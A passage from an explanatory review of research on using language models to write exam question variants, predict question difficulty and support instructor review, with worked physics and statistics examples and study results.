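Here μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and θ is the angle of the force, which is negative if the force points downward. If the result was negative or outside the estimated range, ChatGPT had to draw new numbers. Without the check for negative results, some students would get an impossible problem, because a downward push presses the object into the floor and increases the friction. With μ = 0.9, a push angled more than about 48° downward can't keep the object moving, however strong it is, and the formula gives a negative force.

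The third prompt selected the unknown and turned each scene and its numbers into a problem, with instructions about units and significant figures. The fourth produced step-by-step solutions, and the fifth put everything into a fixed data format. The finished banks include files that instructors can import into Canvas, a learning management system.

### One variant worked out

In one of the resulting problems, a dog pulls a 10.21 kg sled along an icy path at a steady speed. The rope makes an angle of 31.21° with the horizontal, the coefficient of friction is 0.59, and students have to find the force.

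Because the speed is constant, the forces balance in both directions. If N is the upward force from the ground,

F cos θ = μN (horizontal)
N + F sin θ = mg (vertical)

Substituting N = mg − F sin θ into the first equation gives the formula above. With the numbers filled in,

F = (0.59 × 10.21 × 9.81) ÷ (0.855 + 0.59 × 0.518) = 59.09 ÷ 1.161 = 50.90 N.

A student who forgets that the rope supports some of the sled's weight will set the normal force equal to mg and get 69.09 N. That answer would make a good distractor in a multiple-choice version.

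The problem has two weaknesses that checking the calculation won't reveal. It doesn't say whether the rope slopes upward or downward from the sled. Most students will imagine it sloping up to the dog, but anyone who imagines it sloping down will get 107.53 N. The friction coefficient of 0.59 is also far too high for a sled on ice, where it would normally be below 0.1. The second prompt specified that the mass should suit the object, but not that the friction should suit the surface.

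In another variant from the same bank, a traveller drags a backpack with a force of 59.81 N at 37.92° upward, the coefficient of friction is 0.73, and the unknown is the mass. A student can use the horizontal equation to find N = 64.63 N and then the vertical equation to find m = 10.34 kg. The dog problem uses the same physics, but its algebra is harder because the unknown force appears in both equations and the student has to solve them together.

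### How students did on the variants

Liu and colleagues used 20 of their banks in three midterm exams on a physics course with more than 220 students. Each exam had seven problems, and every student got a randomly chosen variant of each (one problem on the third exam did not come from a bank). The banks for one midterm held between 10 and 26 variants each, enough for more than 800 million versions of the exam. Students could practise on the complete banks for one to three weeks beforehand and knew that the exam problems would come from them.

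The average proportion correct was 71.4%, which the instructor considered comparable to results on similar problems in earlier semesters. In 15 of the 20 banks, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in difficulty between variants. The standard deviation of the variants' proportions correct averaged 15.4 percentage points per bank.

Much of that spread is probably due to chance. A typical variant had only about ten answers, so the percentage correct would vary with a standard deviation of about 14 points even if the variants were equally difficult. Subtracting the variance expected from chance in each bank leaves a real standard deviation of roughly 7 or 8 points on average. For a variant one standard deviation harder than the average, about 64% of answers would be correct instead of 71%.

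The absence of a significant difference in 15 banks is therefore weak evidence that their variants were equally difficult. Suppose the true percentage of correct answers varies across a bank's 20 variants with a standard deviation of 10 points, from about 50% for the hardest to about 90% for the easiest. With 12 answers per variant, a test at the usual 5% level would miss this variation more than half the time. In the five banks that did show a significant difference, Liu and colleagues could not identify which variants were responsible. They also tried using language models as trial students, which can help identify suspicious variants before an exam.

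The practice period may have helped make the variants similar in difficulty, because students who have already seen a question's story are less likely to be confused by it. An instructor who keeps the question bank secret may see larger differences between variants.

### Errors in automatically generated variants

Wu and Ismaili tried to produce variants that need no human revision. They built a website where an instructor uploads existing questions and receives new ones as a PDF. The website uses a chain of LLM agents, each responsible for one task, such as extracting the original questions, solving them or writing the new ones. The instructor doesn't have to write prompts or set limits for each problem.

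To test it, they uploaded 13 multiple-choice questions that a mechanics course had used in quizzes for three years. They ran the system 20 times, and one run failed. The other 19 runs produced 247 questions, which both researchers rated independently before discussing their disagreements.

| | All | Conceptual | Numerical, abstract | Numerical, with a story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same physics content | 95% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
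| Same logic in the distractors | 59% | 68% | 67% | 47% |
| Different scenario | 69% | 99% | 5% | 97% |
| Free of physics errors | 94% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Solvable as written | 89% | 76% | 100% | 92% |

Wu and Ismaili conclude that most of the questions are directly usable, but whether they are depends on how much the distractors matter. At most 59% of the questions met every criterion. A question with altered distractors may be fine for practice, but on an exam with several versions, one student may face a tempting wrong answer that another doesn't, even though both questions test the same physics.

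The error rates are also too high for an exam that nobody reviews. If 11% of questions are not solvable as written, a 40-question exam would contain about four unsolvable questions. The percentages are not very precise, though, because all 247 questions came from 13 originals, each with 19 variants. About 18 of the 76 conceptual questions were unsolvable, and a single problematic original could account for nearly all of them.

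One faulty question involved a drone that detects a signal at position 4î + 7ĵ megametres from its base. The notation means 4 megametres along one axis and 7 along the other, so the distance is √(4² + 7²) = √65, or about 8.06 megametres. The options were 11, 8, 7 and "None of the above". The system marked the last one as correct because 8.06 is not exactly 8, but Wu and Ismaili regard 8 as the correct answer. A student who calculated 8.06, rounded it and chose 8 would have lost the mark despite understanding the physics.

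The distractors had changed too. The original question used both components of the position as wrong answers, to catch students who confuse a component with the distance. The new question kept only one of them, 7, and replaced the other with 11, the sum of the two.

Recalculating the distance would not have caught the wrong key, because the system's arithmetic was right. A better safeguard is to restrict the numbers. If the components are 6 and 8, the distance is exactly 10, and a program can fill in 6, 8 and 14 as the distractors. *One Question, Many Forms*, a conference abstract, describes a customised version of ChatGPT that similarly produces wrong answers by identifying the steps of the solution and recombining altered versions of them. The abstract doesn't report how well these answers match students' real mistakes.

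### Templates, single prompts and chained prompts

An instructor can create variants of an exam question by filling in a template, asking an LLM for complete variants in a single prompt, breaking the work into a chain of prompts, or having the LLM write a small program that generates them.

| Method | Control | Variety | Typical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template written by a person | High: code sets the numbers and the key | Low: usually only the numbers change | A wrong formula spoils every variant |
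| Single prompt | Low: the LLM may ignore some limits | High, but with repeats | Wrong keys, missing or duplicate questions |
| Chained prompts with code | High for numbers, lower for wording | High: new stories as well as new numbers | Ambiguous wording, numbers that don't fit the story |
| Program written by an LLM | High: a person can inspect and correct the code | Low if only the numbers change | Missing constraints, or constraints so tight that few variants are possible |

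Direct evidence that chained prompts work better than single prompts is limited. In *Reliable generation of isomorphic physics problems using ChatGPT*, Chen made two banks of physics problems with chained prompts and compared them with the results of simpler prompts. The chained prompts produced better and more consistent problems. Chen developed the method and also co-authored the study by Liu and colleagues, so an independent comparison with more banks would be useful.

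Chaining also doesn't guarantee good questions. Wu and Ismaili's system is a chain with access to code, yet it often failed to preserve the logic of the distractors. Liu and colleagues decided separately for each bank what could vary and by how much, and revised the prompts when the output was poor. This extra work probably matters as much as the number of prompts, though neither study tested that.

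*Computational Blueprints* (Kim, Nam and Jo, 2025) provides a larger comparison from school mathematics. It uses a stricter definition than Liu and colleagues, in which the wording stays the same and only the mathematical expressions change. The study tested three methods on 195 problems for grades 4 to 12. In the first, the LLM wrote complete problems along with a program to check them. In the second, it produced only the numbers, and a template turned them into text. In the third, it wrote a program that generated the numbers, again with a template for the text.

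| Share of requested variants that were correct | 10 variants | 30 variants | 100 variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM writes complete problems | 39% | 17% | 1% |
| LLM writes the numbers | 85% | 79% | 32% |
| LLM writes a generator program | 93% | 89% | 83% |

The 1% does not mean that 99% of the problems contained mathematical errors, because variants that the LLM failed to deliver also count as failures. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to leave some out when they requested many in one response. Requesting one at a time avoided this but led to more duplicates. Liu and colleagues also found that quality declined in large batches, so instructors who use prompts should ask for perhaps ten variants at a time, as the friction prompts did.

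The generator program was also cheapest, at $0.71 per 1,000 correct problems when Kim and colleagues requested 100 variants of each, compared with $30.03 for complete problems. Both amounts are negligible for a single course, so the more useful advantage is that the instructor can correct a mistake in the program once and regenerate the whole bank.

Kim and colleagues, who work for a company called Turing, then used the generated problems on a commercial learning platform for five months. Students reported errors that needed correcting in about 60 of the 32,131 generated problems (0.187%) and 10 of the 4,404 written by experts (0.227%). Kim and colleagues present this as an error rate 17.8% lower, but with only ten faulty expert-written problems, the difference could easily be chance. Students also had fewer opportunities to notice mistakes in the generated problems, because they attempted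 each one only about six times on average, compared with about 23 times for each expert-written one. The error rate was low in any case, which makes the method attractive for calculations. It is less useful for a question where the numbers hardly matter, such as a logic puzzle about liars and truth-tellers.

A sensible approach for a university exam is to have a program choose the numbers and compute the answer key, and have the LLM write the story for each question. Liu and colleagues did roughly this. The instructor still has to read the text, because a program can confirm that the force is 50.90 N but can't check whether a student will understand which way the rope slopes.

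There is little evidence from other subjects. Tan, Armoush and colleagues looked at 60 studies in *A Review of Automatic Item Generation in the Large Language Model Era* and found that many did not draw on theories of learning or measurement. Thorough evaluation of the generated questions was also missing.

### Why experts and students can disagree

Instructors usually decide whether two problems are equivalent by comparing their solutions, but students may see the same problems differently. *Using Isomorphic Problems to Learn Introductory Physics* (2016) describes earlier research in which experts and novices sorted physics problems by how similar their solutions were. Experts tended to group them by principle, such as conservation of energy, while novices tended to group them by visible features, such as pulleys or inclined planes. If a student recognises a problem by its inclined plane,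 replacing the plane with something else can make the problem harder, even when the solution stays the same.

For example, *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part I* (2016) discusses two problems that require the same principle, but friction speeds an object up in one and slows it down in the other. A student who believes that friction always slows things down will have trouble with only the first. In *Effect of Misconception on Transfer in Problem Solving* (2016), college students received pairs of multiple-choice problems, only one of which involved friction. Their misconceptions about friction were sometimes so strong that seeing the other problem did not help them fully recognise the similarity.

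*Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part II* (2016) offers a possible explanation based on the "knowledge in pieces" view of learning, in which a novice's knowledge consists of many loosely connected ideas and the situation determines which come to mind. The word "friction" may automatically trigger one of these ideas, so the student never thinks to compare the problem with another. An expert has connected the ideas and is less easily misled by the setting. This makes it hard for an instructor to predict which change of story will confuse students.

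The best recent evidence on how often this happens comes from primary schools in Luxembourg. In *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) used 48 templates to generate 612 mathematics questions, most of them based on pictures. The templates did not involve LLMs. For many questions, they kept the mathematics the same and changed only the setting, which they expected to make no difference.

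Changing the setting significantly affected the difficulty of number and arithmetic templates in 6 of 7 cases in grade 1 and 7 of 8 in grade 3, but only 2 of 8 in grade 5. Some of these effects may be small. Hundreds of pupils answered each set of questions, so the study could detect differences that Liu and colleagues would have missed with their 5 to 20 answers per variant.

The decline with age is encouraging for universities, but it may reflect practice more than age. Sonnleitner and colleagues suggest that skills such as carrying in addition stop affecting difficulty once pupils have thoroughly learned them. University students usually take exams on material they have only just met, so they may be closer to the younger children in that respect.

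The Luxembourg study also shows that experts can be wrong about which structural features affect difficulty. For one grade 3 template about even and odd numbers, the features its designers had chosen did not predict difficulty, and each of the 24 questions needed a separate difficulty estimate. When designers classify features as radicals or incidentals, they are therefore making a prediction that students' answers can contradict.

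Most instructors will never have enough answers to test each variant separately, but they can combine variants that share a feature. In the friction bank, 247 students answered 20 variants, or about 12 students each. With groups that small, two variants would have to differ by nearly 60 percentage points for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Grouping the variants by which of the three unknowns students solved for would give about 82 students per group, if the unknowns occurred equally often. A comparison between two of these groups would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 22 points. That is still a large difference, but the comparison could show whether solving for the force is much harder than solving for the mass. If it is, the instructor can keep the same unknown in every variant and change only the numbers and the story.

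## Predicting a question's difficulty before the exam

To make two versions of an exam equally hard, an instructor has to know how hard each question is. No student has answered a new question yet, so the instructor has to predict its difficulty from the text. An LLM can help by labeling questions by difficulty as it writes them, rating existing questions, or taking the exam as a trial student.

Researchers usually evaluate difficulty predictions with a rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the questions with their actual order. It is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. It also indicates how often the prediction identifies the harder of two randomly chosen questions. If difficulties and predictions are both roughly normally distributed, this happens 50% of the time for a correlation of 0, about 65% for 0.45 and about 80% for 0.8. The correlation ignores the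 overall level of difficulty, so predictions can overestimate the percentage of correct answers by 20 points on every question and still have a correlation of 1.

### The label an LLM gives its own question

Instructors can ask an LLM for a mix of easy, medium and hard questions, and it will label each one by difficulty. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, checked such labels over ten weeks in two data science courses at Drexel University. Two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, wrote 378 multiple-choice questions from lecture content, always in sets of two Easy, two Medium and two Hard. Students answered 311 of them in short quizzes during lectures, giving 7,888 responses.

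The correlation between the models' difficulty label and the proportion of wrong answers was 0.06. The models also gave each question a level in Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that rises from recalling facts through applying and analysing them. This level correlated at 0.02 with the proportion of wrong answers, but at 0.90 with the difficulty label. The two ratings were therefore consistent with each other but reflected something other than what students found hard. Questions labelled Hard had longer stems and answer options, and their stems more often contained numbers. However, students found questions with longer options slightly easier (a correlation of −0.18 with difficulty).

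The quizzes were too easy to test the labels well. On about 70% of the questions, every student who answered was right, so those questions showed no differences in difficulty to predict. With about 25 responses per question, one that 3% of students would get wrong has a nearly even chance of showing no errors. Students also answered within minutes of hearing the material, so they may have needed only memory to answer questions meant to require analysis.

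Still, the easy quizzes can't fully explain a correlation so close to zero, because it could have reached nearly 0.8 if the models had labelled as Hard all the questions that anyone got wrong. A more basic problem is that the models had to label two questions in every set Hard, whatever the lecture covered, so a Hard question from a simple lecture could well be easier than a Medium one from a difficult lecture.

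### Asking an LLM to rate existing questions

In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, separately on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with the official difficulties, which are estimated from the answers of very large numbers of students using item response theory (IRT). With the best prompt for each model, the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 for a small Llama model to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures slightly overstate how well the models predict difficulty, because Brant and colleagues chose the best prompts using the same questions.

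All the models underestimated difficulty, OpenAI's o3 by about 3 points and most of the others by about 1. Even with the best prompts, their typical errors were between 1.40 and 2.25 points, while giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a typical error of 1.19. Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings to correct their average roughly halved o3's error, but this cannot correct the order in which a model ranks the questions. Every model still did worse than guessing the average, because its ratings varied too much for how weakly they correlated with actual difficulty.

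About 38% of the questions included a diagram, graph, table or photograph, and the models received only a text description of it. Their errors were generally larger on those questions.

More capable models are particularly prone to underestimating difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models sort reading and writing questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5.4 labelled 92% of the medium questions easy and correctly identified fewer than 5% of the hard ones. The older GPT-4.1 did much better with its randomness setting at zero, sorting 62% of all questions correctly and identifying 43% of the hard ones. Random guessing would get about a third right.

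In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested 21 models on four exams and found an average rank correlation of 0.28 between the models' difficulty ratings and students' results. The correlation was higher for GPT-4.1 (0.44) than for GPT-5 (0.34). The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with students' results, so agreement among several models is not strong evidence that their ratings are right.

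Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the curse of knowledge, in which someone who finds a question trivial has trouble seeing why others don't. Describing the students in the prompt helps somewhat. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to take the role of a weak student, the share of questions it sorted correctly rose from 38% to 49%. Li and colleagues averaged ratings from prompts describing a weak, an average and a strong student with ratings from a prompt describing no student, which raised GPT-5's average correlation from 0.34 to 0.47.

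The newest results are better, at least for medicine. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for a single difficulty rating of each question from two American licensing exams. The correlation with actual difficulty was 0.44 on the USMLE, which doctors take, and 0.49 on the PANCE, which physician assistants take. In tests by Li and colleagues, earlier models had lower correlations on USMLE questions, at 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for GPT-5.

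The two teams used different prompts, and the USMLE questions have been public since 2024, so some models may have been trained on them. The PANCE difficulties were not public, so the 0.49 result is more convincing. The trend does not hold for every subject. On mathematics questions from the SAT, a college admission test, the correlation fell from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.25 for GPT-5.

### Comparing two questions at a time

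A rating requires the LLM to know how able the students are, whereas deciding which of two questions is harder depends on this much less. Xiong and colleagues therefore also had six open models, which an institution can run on its own computers, compare questions in pairs. They presented every pair twice, in both orders, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a difficulty score, d, for each question:

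P(A judged harder than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(d_A − d_B))

This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the student. If question A's score is 1 higher than question B's, the model should select A as the harder question in 73% of comparisons.

The best of the six, Gemma 4 31B, reached a correlation of 0.42 on the USMLE when it compared questions in pairs and 0.35 when it rated them. On the PANCE the two correlations were closer, at 0.44 and 0.41. Most models needed 10 to 15 comparisons per question to get about 95% of the correlation they reached with 40. For an exam bank of 40 questions, ten comparisons each means 200 pairs, or 400 requests if each pair is shown in both orders. That is practical for a single course, and with a local model the questions stay within the university.

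Gemma picked the harder question in about 64% of all pairs and more than 80% of those furthest apart in difficulty. It was less accurate when the questions were close in difficulty, which is a serious limitation for building exam versions, because variants of one question are supposed to be similarly difficult. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the correlations are too weak to replace testing questions on people.

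### Language models as trial students

An instructor can have many language models answer a question and count how many get it right, instead of asking for an opinion about its difficulty. The obstacle is that good models rarely make mistakes. Li and colleagues looked at the third of USMLE questions that people found hardest, and more than 90% of their models answered 70% of those questions correctly. Telling a model to answer as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

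Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, used a finer measure, the probability that each of 18 models gave to every answer option. They adjusted these probabilities to match real students' choices overall as closely as possible. A model that resembles students should give the right answer a higher probability on questions that more students answer correctly.

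Correlations were strongest on an English reading test for intermediate learners, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56, and mostly weak elsewhere. On some history questions for fourth-graders, several models were more confident about the ones that pupils found harder.

The models were also poor at predicting which wrong answers students would choose. Säuberli and colleagues compared them with a baseline that gave every question the same chance of a correct answer and split the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models beat it, and only on the intermediate reading test. LLMs used as trial students are therefore unlikely to catch the implausible distractors that make some AI-written questions too easy. The researchers advise against piloting exams with LLMs that haven't been further trained on human responses.

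A more favourable result comes from school mathematics. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated whole classes answering 631 multiple-choice questions from a national assessment of American pupils. In each class, 25% of pupils were below the basic level, 35% at basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced, and a prompt described each pupil's level. The proportion of simulated pupils who answered correctly correlated with the real proportion at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

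Weaker models predicted difficulty better. The Gemma models, which could solve 56% to 83% of the questions when not playing a pupil, gave better predictions than Llama and Qwen models, most of which could solve over 90%. A model has to get some questions wrong for its mistakes to indicate which ones are difficult.

A university instructor may not do as well. The correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 are the best that Acquaye and colleagues obtained from many combinations of models and prompts, and an instructor with a new exam can't know in advance which combination will work best. The questions and pupils' results are also on a public website, so the models may have seen them in training. Xiong and colleagues also used trial students on the two medical exams, and no single measure from any model correlated above 0.39 with real difficulty.

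### Trial students for variants of one question

Liu and colleagues used trial students for a harder task, finding differences in difficulty between physics problems meant to be equally difficult. They gave 20 of their banks to 17 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model solved each variant once. They prompted all the models to act as expert physics solvers, so the answers varied because the models differed in ability, not because of role-play.

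Students had answered questions from 13 of these banks in exams. The correlation between models' and students' accuracy within a bank ranged from −0.37 to 0.54 and averaged about 0.11. The average is low partly because each variant had few student answers, so even a perfect prediction would typically have reached only about 0.5.

Students' results showed significant differences in difficulty within three of the 13 banks. The models' results flagged two of those three, as well as two banks in which students' results showed no significant difference.

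| | Students' results uneven | No significant difference among students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by models | 2 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 8 |

Flagging four of the 13 banks at random would catch at least two of the three uneven ones about 20% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the method works. But some of the false alarms may be correct, because the student data could easily have missed real differences. One of these two banks also relied on a figure that the models could not see, which is a good reason to leave such questions out of a text-only test.

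Liu and colleagues found that model size mattered. The smallest models failed nearly every question and the largest solved nearly all of them, so neither group's results helped much in distinguishing the variants. They recommend using models whose accuracy is close to the students'.

### What the models' mistakes reveal

The wrong solutions may be more useful than the counts. Liu and colleagues read Qwen3-32B's solutions to problems about energy that many of the models had failed.

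In one, a 250 kg boat moves towards a dock at 3.0 m/s. It coasts for 5.0 m against a constant drag of 150 N from the water, then hits an elastic net, which stretches by 2.0 m before the boat stops. Students have to find the net's spring constant, k. The boat starts with ½ × 250 × 3.0² = 1,125 J of kinetic energy. It is still in the water while the net stretches, so drag acts over the full 7.0 m and removes 1,050 J. The net absorbs the remaining 75 J:

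½ × k × 2.0² = 75, so k = 37.5 N/m.

In the boat problem, the model applied the drag only to the first 5.0 m, which left 375 J for the net and gave k = 187.5 N/m, five times the correct value. The problem was also among the hardest in its bank for students. Its physics is the same as in the other variants, but the student has to picture the boat still moving through water. Adding "the drag continues while the net stretches" would remove that extra step.

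Another problem has a ball rolling into a 2.0 m patch of mud and hitting an elastic band "nearing the middle of the mud patch". The intended distance before the band is about 1.0 m, but the model used the full 2.0 m and didn't account for the band being inside the mud. Students also did badly, partly because "nearing the middle" is a strange way to specify a distance they need for a calculation. An instructor could write "after 1.0 m" instead.

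In the third problem, a stunt performer falls 15 m onto a crash mat, which compresses by 1.5 m and exerts an upward force of 5,000 N. It is unclear whether the 15 m includes the compression. If it does, the performer's mass is 51.0 kg. If the 15 m ends at the top of the uncompressed mat, the mass is 46.3 kg. Students' marks showed nothing unusual, because some students had asked about the height during the exam and the instructor had clarified it for the whole class. The models did expose the ambiguity, which an instructor could have fixed before the exam.

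A second bank contained problems on the moment of inertia of objects made from several parts. Students did about 20 percentage points worse on three of these problems, which were also among the four hardest for the models. In all three, a thin ring turned about a point on its edge, and the models often omitted or misapplied the correction for an object that does not turn about its centre. An instructor could either use this arrangement in every variant or leave it out of all of them.

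Liu and colleagues chose these two banks because both students' and models' results were uneven, so the examples are a best case for the method. Still, reading a few wrong solutions takes little effort, and an instructor can judge whether each one points to a real ambiguity. This makes the method a good addition to the instructor's own review.

### Calibrating with questions of known difficulty

Each kind of prediction is useful for a different task. Difficulty labels are good enough for asking an LLM to write a varied set of questions, but two exam versions with the same number of Hard labels may not be equally hard. Ratings and comparisons can identify questions that are likely to be unusually easy or difficult, so the instructor can recheck them. Trial students are most useful for finding unclear wording and variants that need an extra step.

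To estimate difficulty numerically, an instructor needs some old questions with known results. These should come from the same course, use the same format as the new questions and cover a wide range of difficulty. The instructor mixes the old and new questions, hides the results, and asks the LLM to predict the percentage of students who will answer each one correctly.

Suppose past students averaged 68% on eight old questions and the LLM predicts an average of 82%. The predictions are 14 points too optimistic. It is tempting to subtract 14 from each prediction for a new question, so that a prediction of 62% becomes 48%. But this treats the differences between the LLM's predictions as fully reliable. If the correlation with real difficulty is 0.45 and the predictions vary about as much as the real percentages, a better estimate is

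68 + 0.45 × (62 − 82) = 59%.

The LLM's prediction for the new question is 20 points below its average prediction. Because the correlation between predicted and real percentages is 0.45, the instructor should expect the real percentage to be only 9 points below the students' average (0.45 × 20). If the predicted and real percentages have different standard deviations, the instructor also has to multiply the 0.45 by the ratio of the real standard deviation to the predicted one.

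Eight questions are enough for a rough correction of the average, but far too few to estimate the correlation. An observed correlation of 0.45 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. Until the instructor has results for perhaps 50 questions, using a value of about 0.4 from published studies is safer, or a lower one for subjects where LLMs have done worse. The old results are also uncertain. If 40 students took a question and 68% got it right, that percentage has a standard error of about 7 points.

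Putting the old questions and their difficulties in the prompt as examples is simpler but less dependable. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 three examples, the share of questions it sorted correctly rose only from 39% to 42%, and GPT-4.1's share fell from 62% to 54%.

An instructor can also use an LLM to compare each new question with old ones. If the LLM rates a question harder than old ones that 75% and 85% of students got right, but easier than those that 45% and 55% got right, then around 65% of students will probably get the new question right. Xiong and colleagues suggest comparing new questions with an existing bank, although they did not test this method with so few old questions.

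Even a well-calibrated prediction leaves a lot of uncertainty about a single question. If real difficulties have a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions with a correlation of 0.45 have a typical error of 20 × √(1 − 0.45²), or about 18 points. The real difficulties of the physics variants typically differed from their bank's average by only 7 or 8 points. If every version of an exam needs a friction problem, the instructor should therefore draw it from a carefully made friction bank rather than choose different problems that an LLM rates equally hard.

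## Instructor review before use

Even when exam questions are equally difficult, one can be unfair because its answer key is wrong or it covers a topic the course left out. Instructors rarely test exam questions on students beforehand, so their own review is the main chance to catch these faults before anyone loses marks. Reviewers catch many of them, but there is little evidence on how many they miss.

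### A review in six steps

Suppose an LLM drafts this question for a statistics course and records D as the key:

> A study estimates the difference between two group means, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 5.3. Which statement is correct?
> A. There is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between 2.1 and 5.3.
> B. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.
> C. 95% of the data lie between 2.1 and 5.3.
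> D. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference.

A hurried reviewer might well approve it, but it has two serious faults.

1. Solve the question before looking at the key. An instructor who sees "D" first is likely to check only whether D is right, which it is. Song and Weber, in *Human-in-the-loop AI*, a guide for medical educators, suggest having the LLM explain why its key is right and each distractor is wrong. It is best to read these explanations after settling on an answer, because a fluent one can make a wrong key convincing.
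2. Look for a second defensible answer by trying to argue for each distractor. The interval does not include zero, so by the usual test the difference is significant at the 5% level, and B is also correct. A student who chose it would lose a mark for a true statement.
3. Find where the course taught the material. Song and Weber recommend tracing every question to a specific page or section of the source. A question can be correct and still depend on a term or method that students have never met.
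4. For each distractor, name the mistake that would lead a student to it. A student who chooses C is confusing individual measurements with a difference between averages. If no such mistake comes to mind, few students are likely to choose the option. B needs replacing, and "There is a 5% probability that the two groups have the same mean" would work well, because students often misread significance tests that way.
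5. Check the wording and look for cues that give the answer away. D is much longer than the other options, so a student could guess it without knowing any statistics. Experts found this flaw in 59 of 271 questions, more often than any other, according to Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*. Nguyen (2026), in *Hidden pitfalls in AI-generated MCQs*, also noticed options that repeated words from the stem, and sets of questions in which A was seldom the key. Shortening D to "About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true difference" would make it less conspicuous.
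6. Record the decision, the edits and the reasons for them, and solve the question again if anything has changed. The record helps if a student later challenges the question, and recurring faults show what to change in the prompt. Solving it again matters because edits can create new problems. Moore and Diana describe a trial in which an AI system revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Experts judged 17 of the results flawless, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

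### How many drafts reviewers reject

Rejection rates for AI-generated questions vary widely. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* (Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 19 educators at an American hospital reviewed 260 GPT-4 questions for trainee pathologists. They kept 41.5% unchanged, edited 33.1% and discarded 25.4%. Only 14 of the 66 discarded questions had technical faults, such as a missing correct answer. Another 28 were too easy, too hard or too obscure, and 19 had the wrong focus for the teaching session. A reviewer needs to know the students and the course to spot most of these problems.

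In *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration Support Feasible Development of Curriculum-Aligned Open-Access Board-Style Questions*, subject experts reviewed 100 AI-written anatomy questions and found 17 unusable, mostly because of factual errors. They rejected another 32 because they disliked the structure or the question did not fit the curriculum. Of the remaining 51, 33 needed no changes. In *Can students identify AI?*, an expert panel at Saarland University in Germany eliminated a smaller share of its AI drafts, 18.2%. The panel also noticed distractors in which patients were sent to a specialist for an abdominal ultrasound, which family doctors there routinely do themselves.

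These rates reflect the reviewers' standards as well as the quality of the drafts. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), eight experienced high-school teachers rated AI-written exercises. Of the 37 exercises that two teachers rated, 26 were rated good by both. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the pathology questions had only one reviewer, so another reviewer might have discarded a rather different quarter of them.

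AI drafting can save a lot of time even with a thorough review. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, Law, So and colleagues (2025) recorded the work that went into two sets of 100 questions for the exam that admits doctors to emergency medicine training in Hong Kong. ChatGPT-4o wrote one set and 26 experts the other.

| Person-hours for 100 questions | ChatGPT-4o | Experts |
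| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and prompts | 2.5 | 2 |
| Writing | 2 | 71 |
| Review | 15 | 17 |
| Corrections | 4 | 5 |
| Editing | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24.5 | 96 |

Nearly all the time saved was in writing the questions. Review took about nine minutes of reviewers' time per AI-written question, only slightly less than for the experts' questions. Instructors who designed ten questions about charts with the AI tool *VizQStudio* (2026) spent a similar 9.6 minutes on each and revised it 8.3 times on average. Comparisons that count only drafting time exaggerate the benefit. For example, *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* reports that writing questions took 5 to 15 minutes with ChatGPT and 30 to 60 minutes for educators, but that all the ChatGPT questions needed editing.

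The Hong Kong reviewers found factual errors in six AI-written questions and four of the experts' questions. They judged 14 AI-written questions and one expert question to be at the wrong level for the exam. The reviewers knew which questions were AI-written, which may have influenced their judgments. They sent the faulty questions back for correction and then approved both sets, but the AI-written set was still easier. The 24 doctors answered 78% of the AI-written questions correctly, compared with 69% of the experts' questions, even though they took the AI-written set as a mock exam three weeks earlier and so had less time to prepare.

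### Revising parallel exams at Franklin University Switzerland

Burke's case study from spring 2025 shows the kinds of faults an instructor can catch when reviewing many versions of one exam. The aim was to make about two dozen versions of a take-home exam with ChatGPT's o4-mini-high model. One draft told students to compare Tesla's volatility "between 2020–2021", which left unclear whether to use daily, monthly or yearly figures. The instructor had ChatGPT specify daily closing prices from 8 September to 8 October 2020 and define volatility as the standard deviation of daily returns.

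In another draft, students had to analyse Airbnb hosts with more than eight apartments in Austin. The wording was fine, but the instructor checked the data and found that almost no hosts had that many. The instructor then lowered the threshold to three apartments and required at least 100 listings. To solve a question that relies on data or software, the instructor has to carry out the task.

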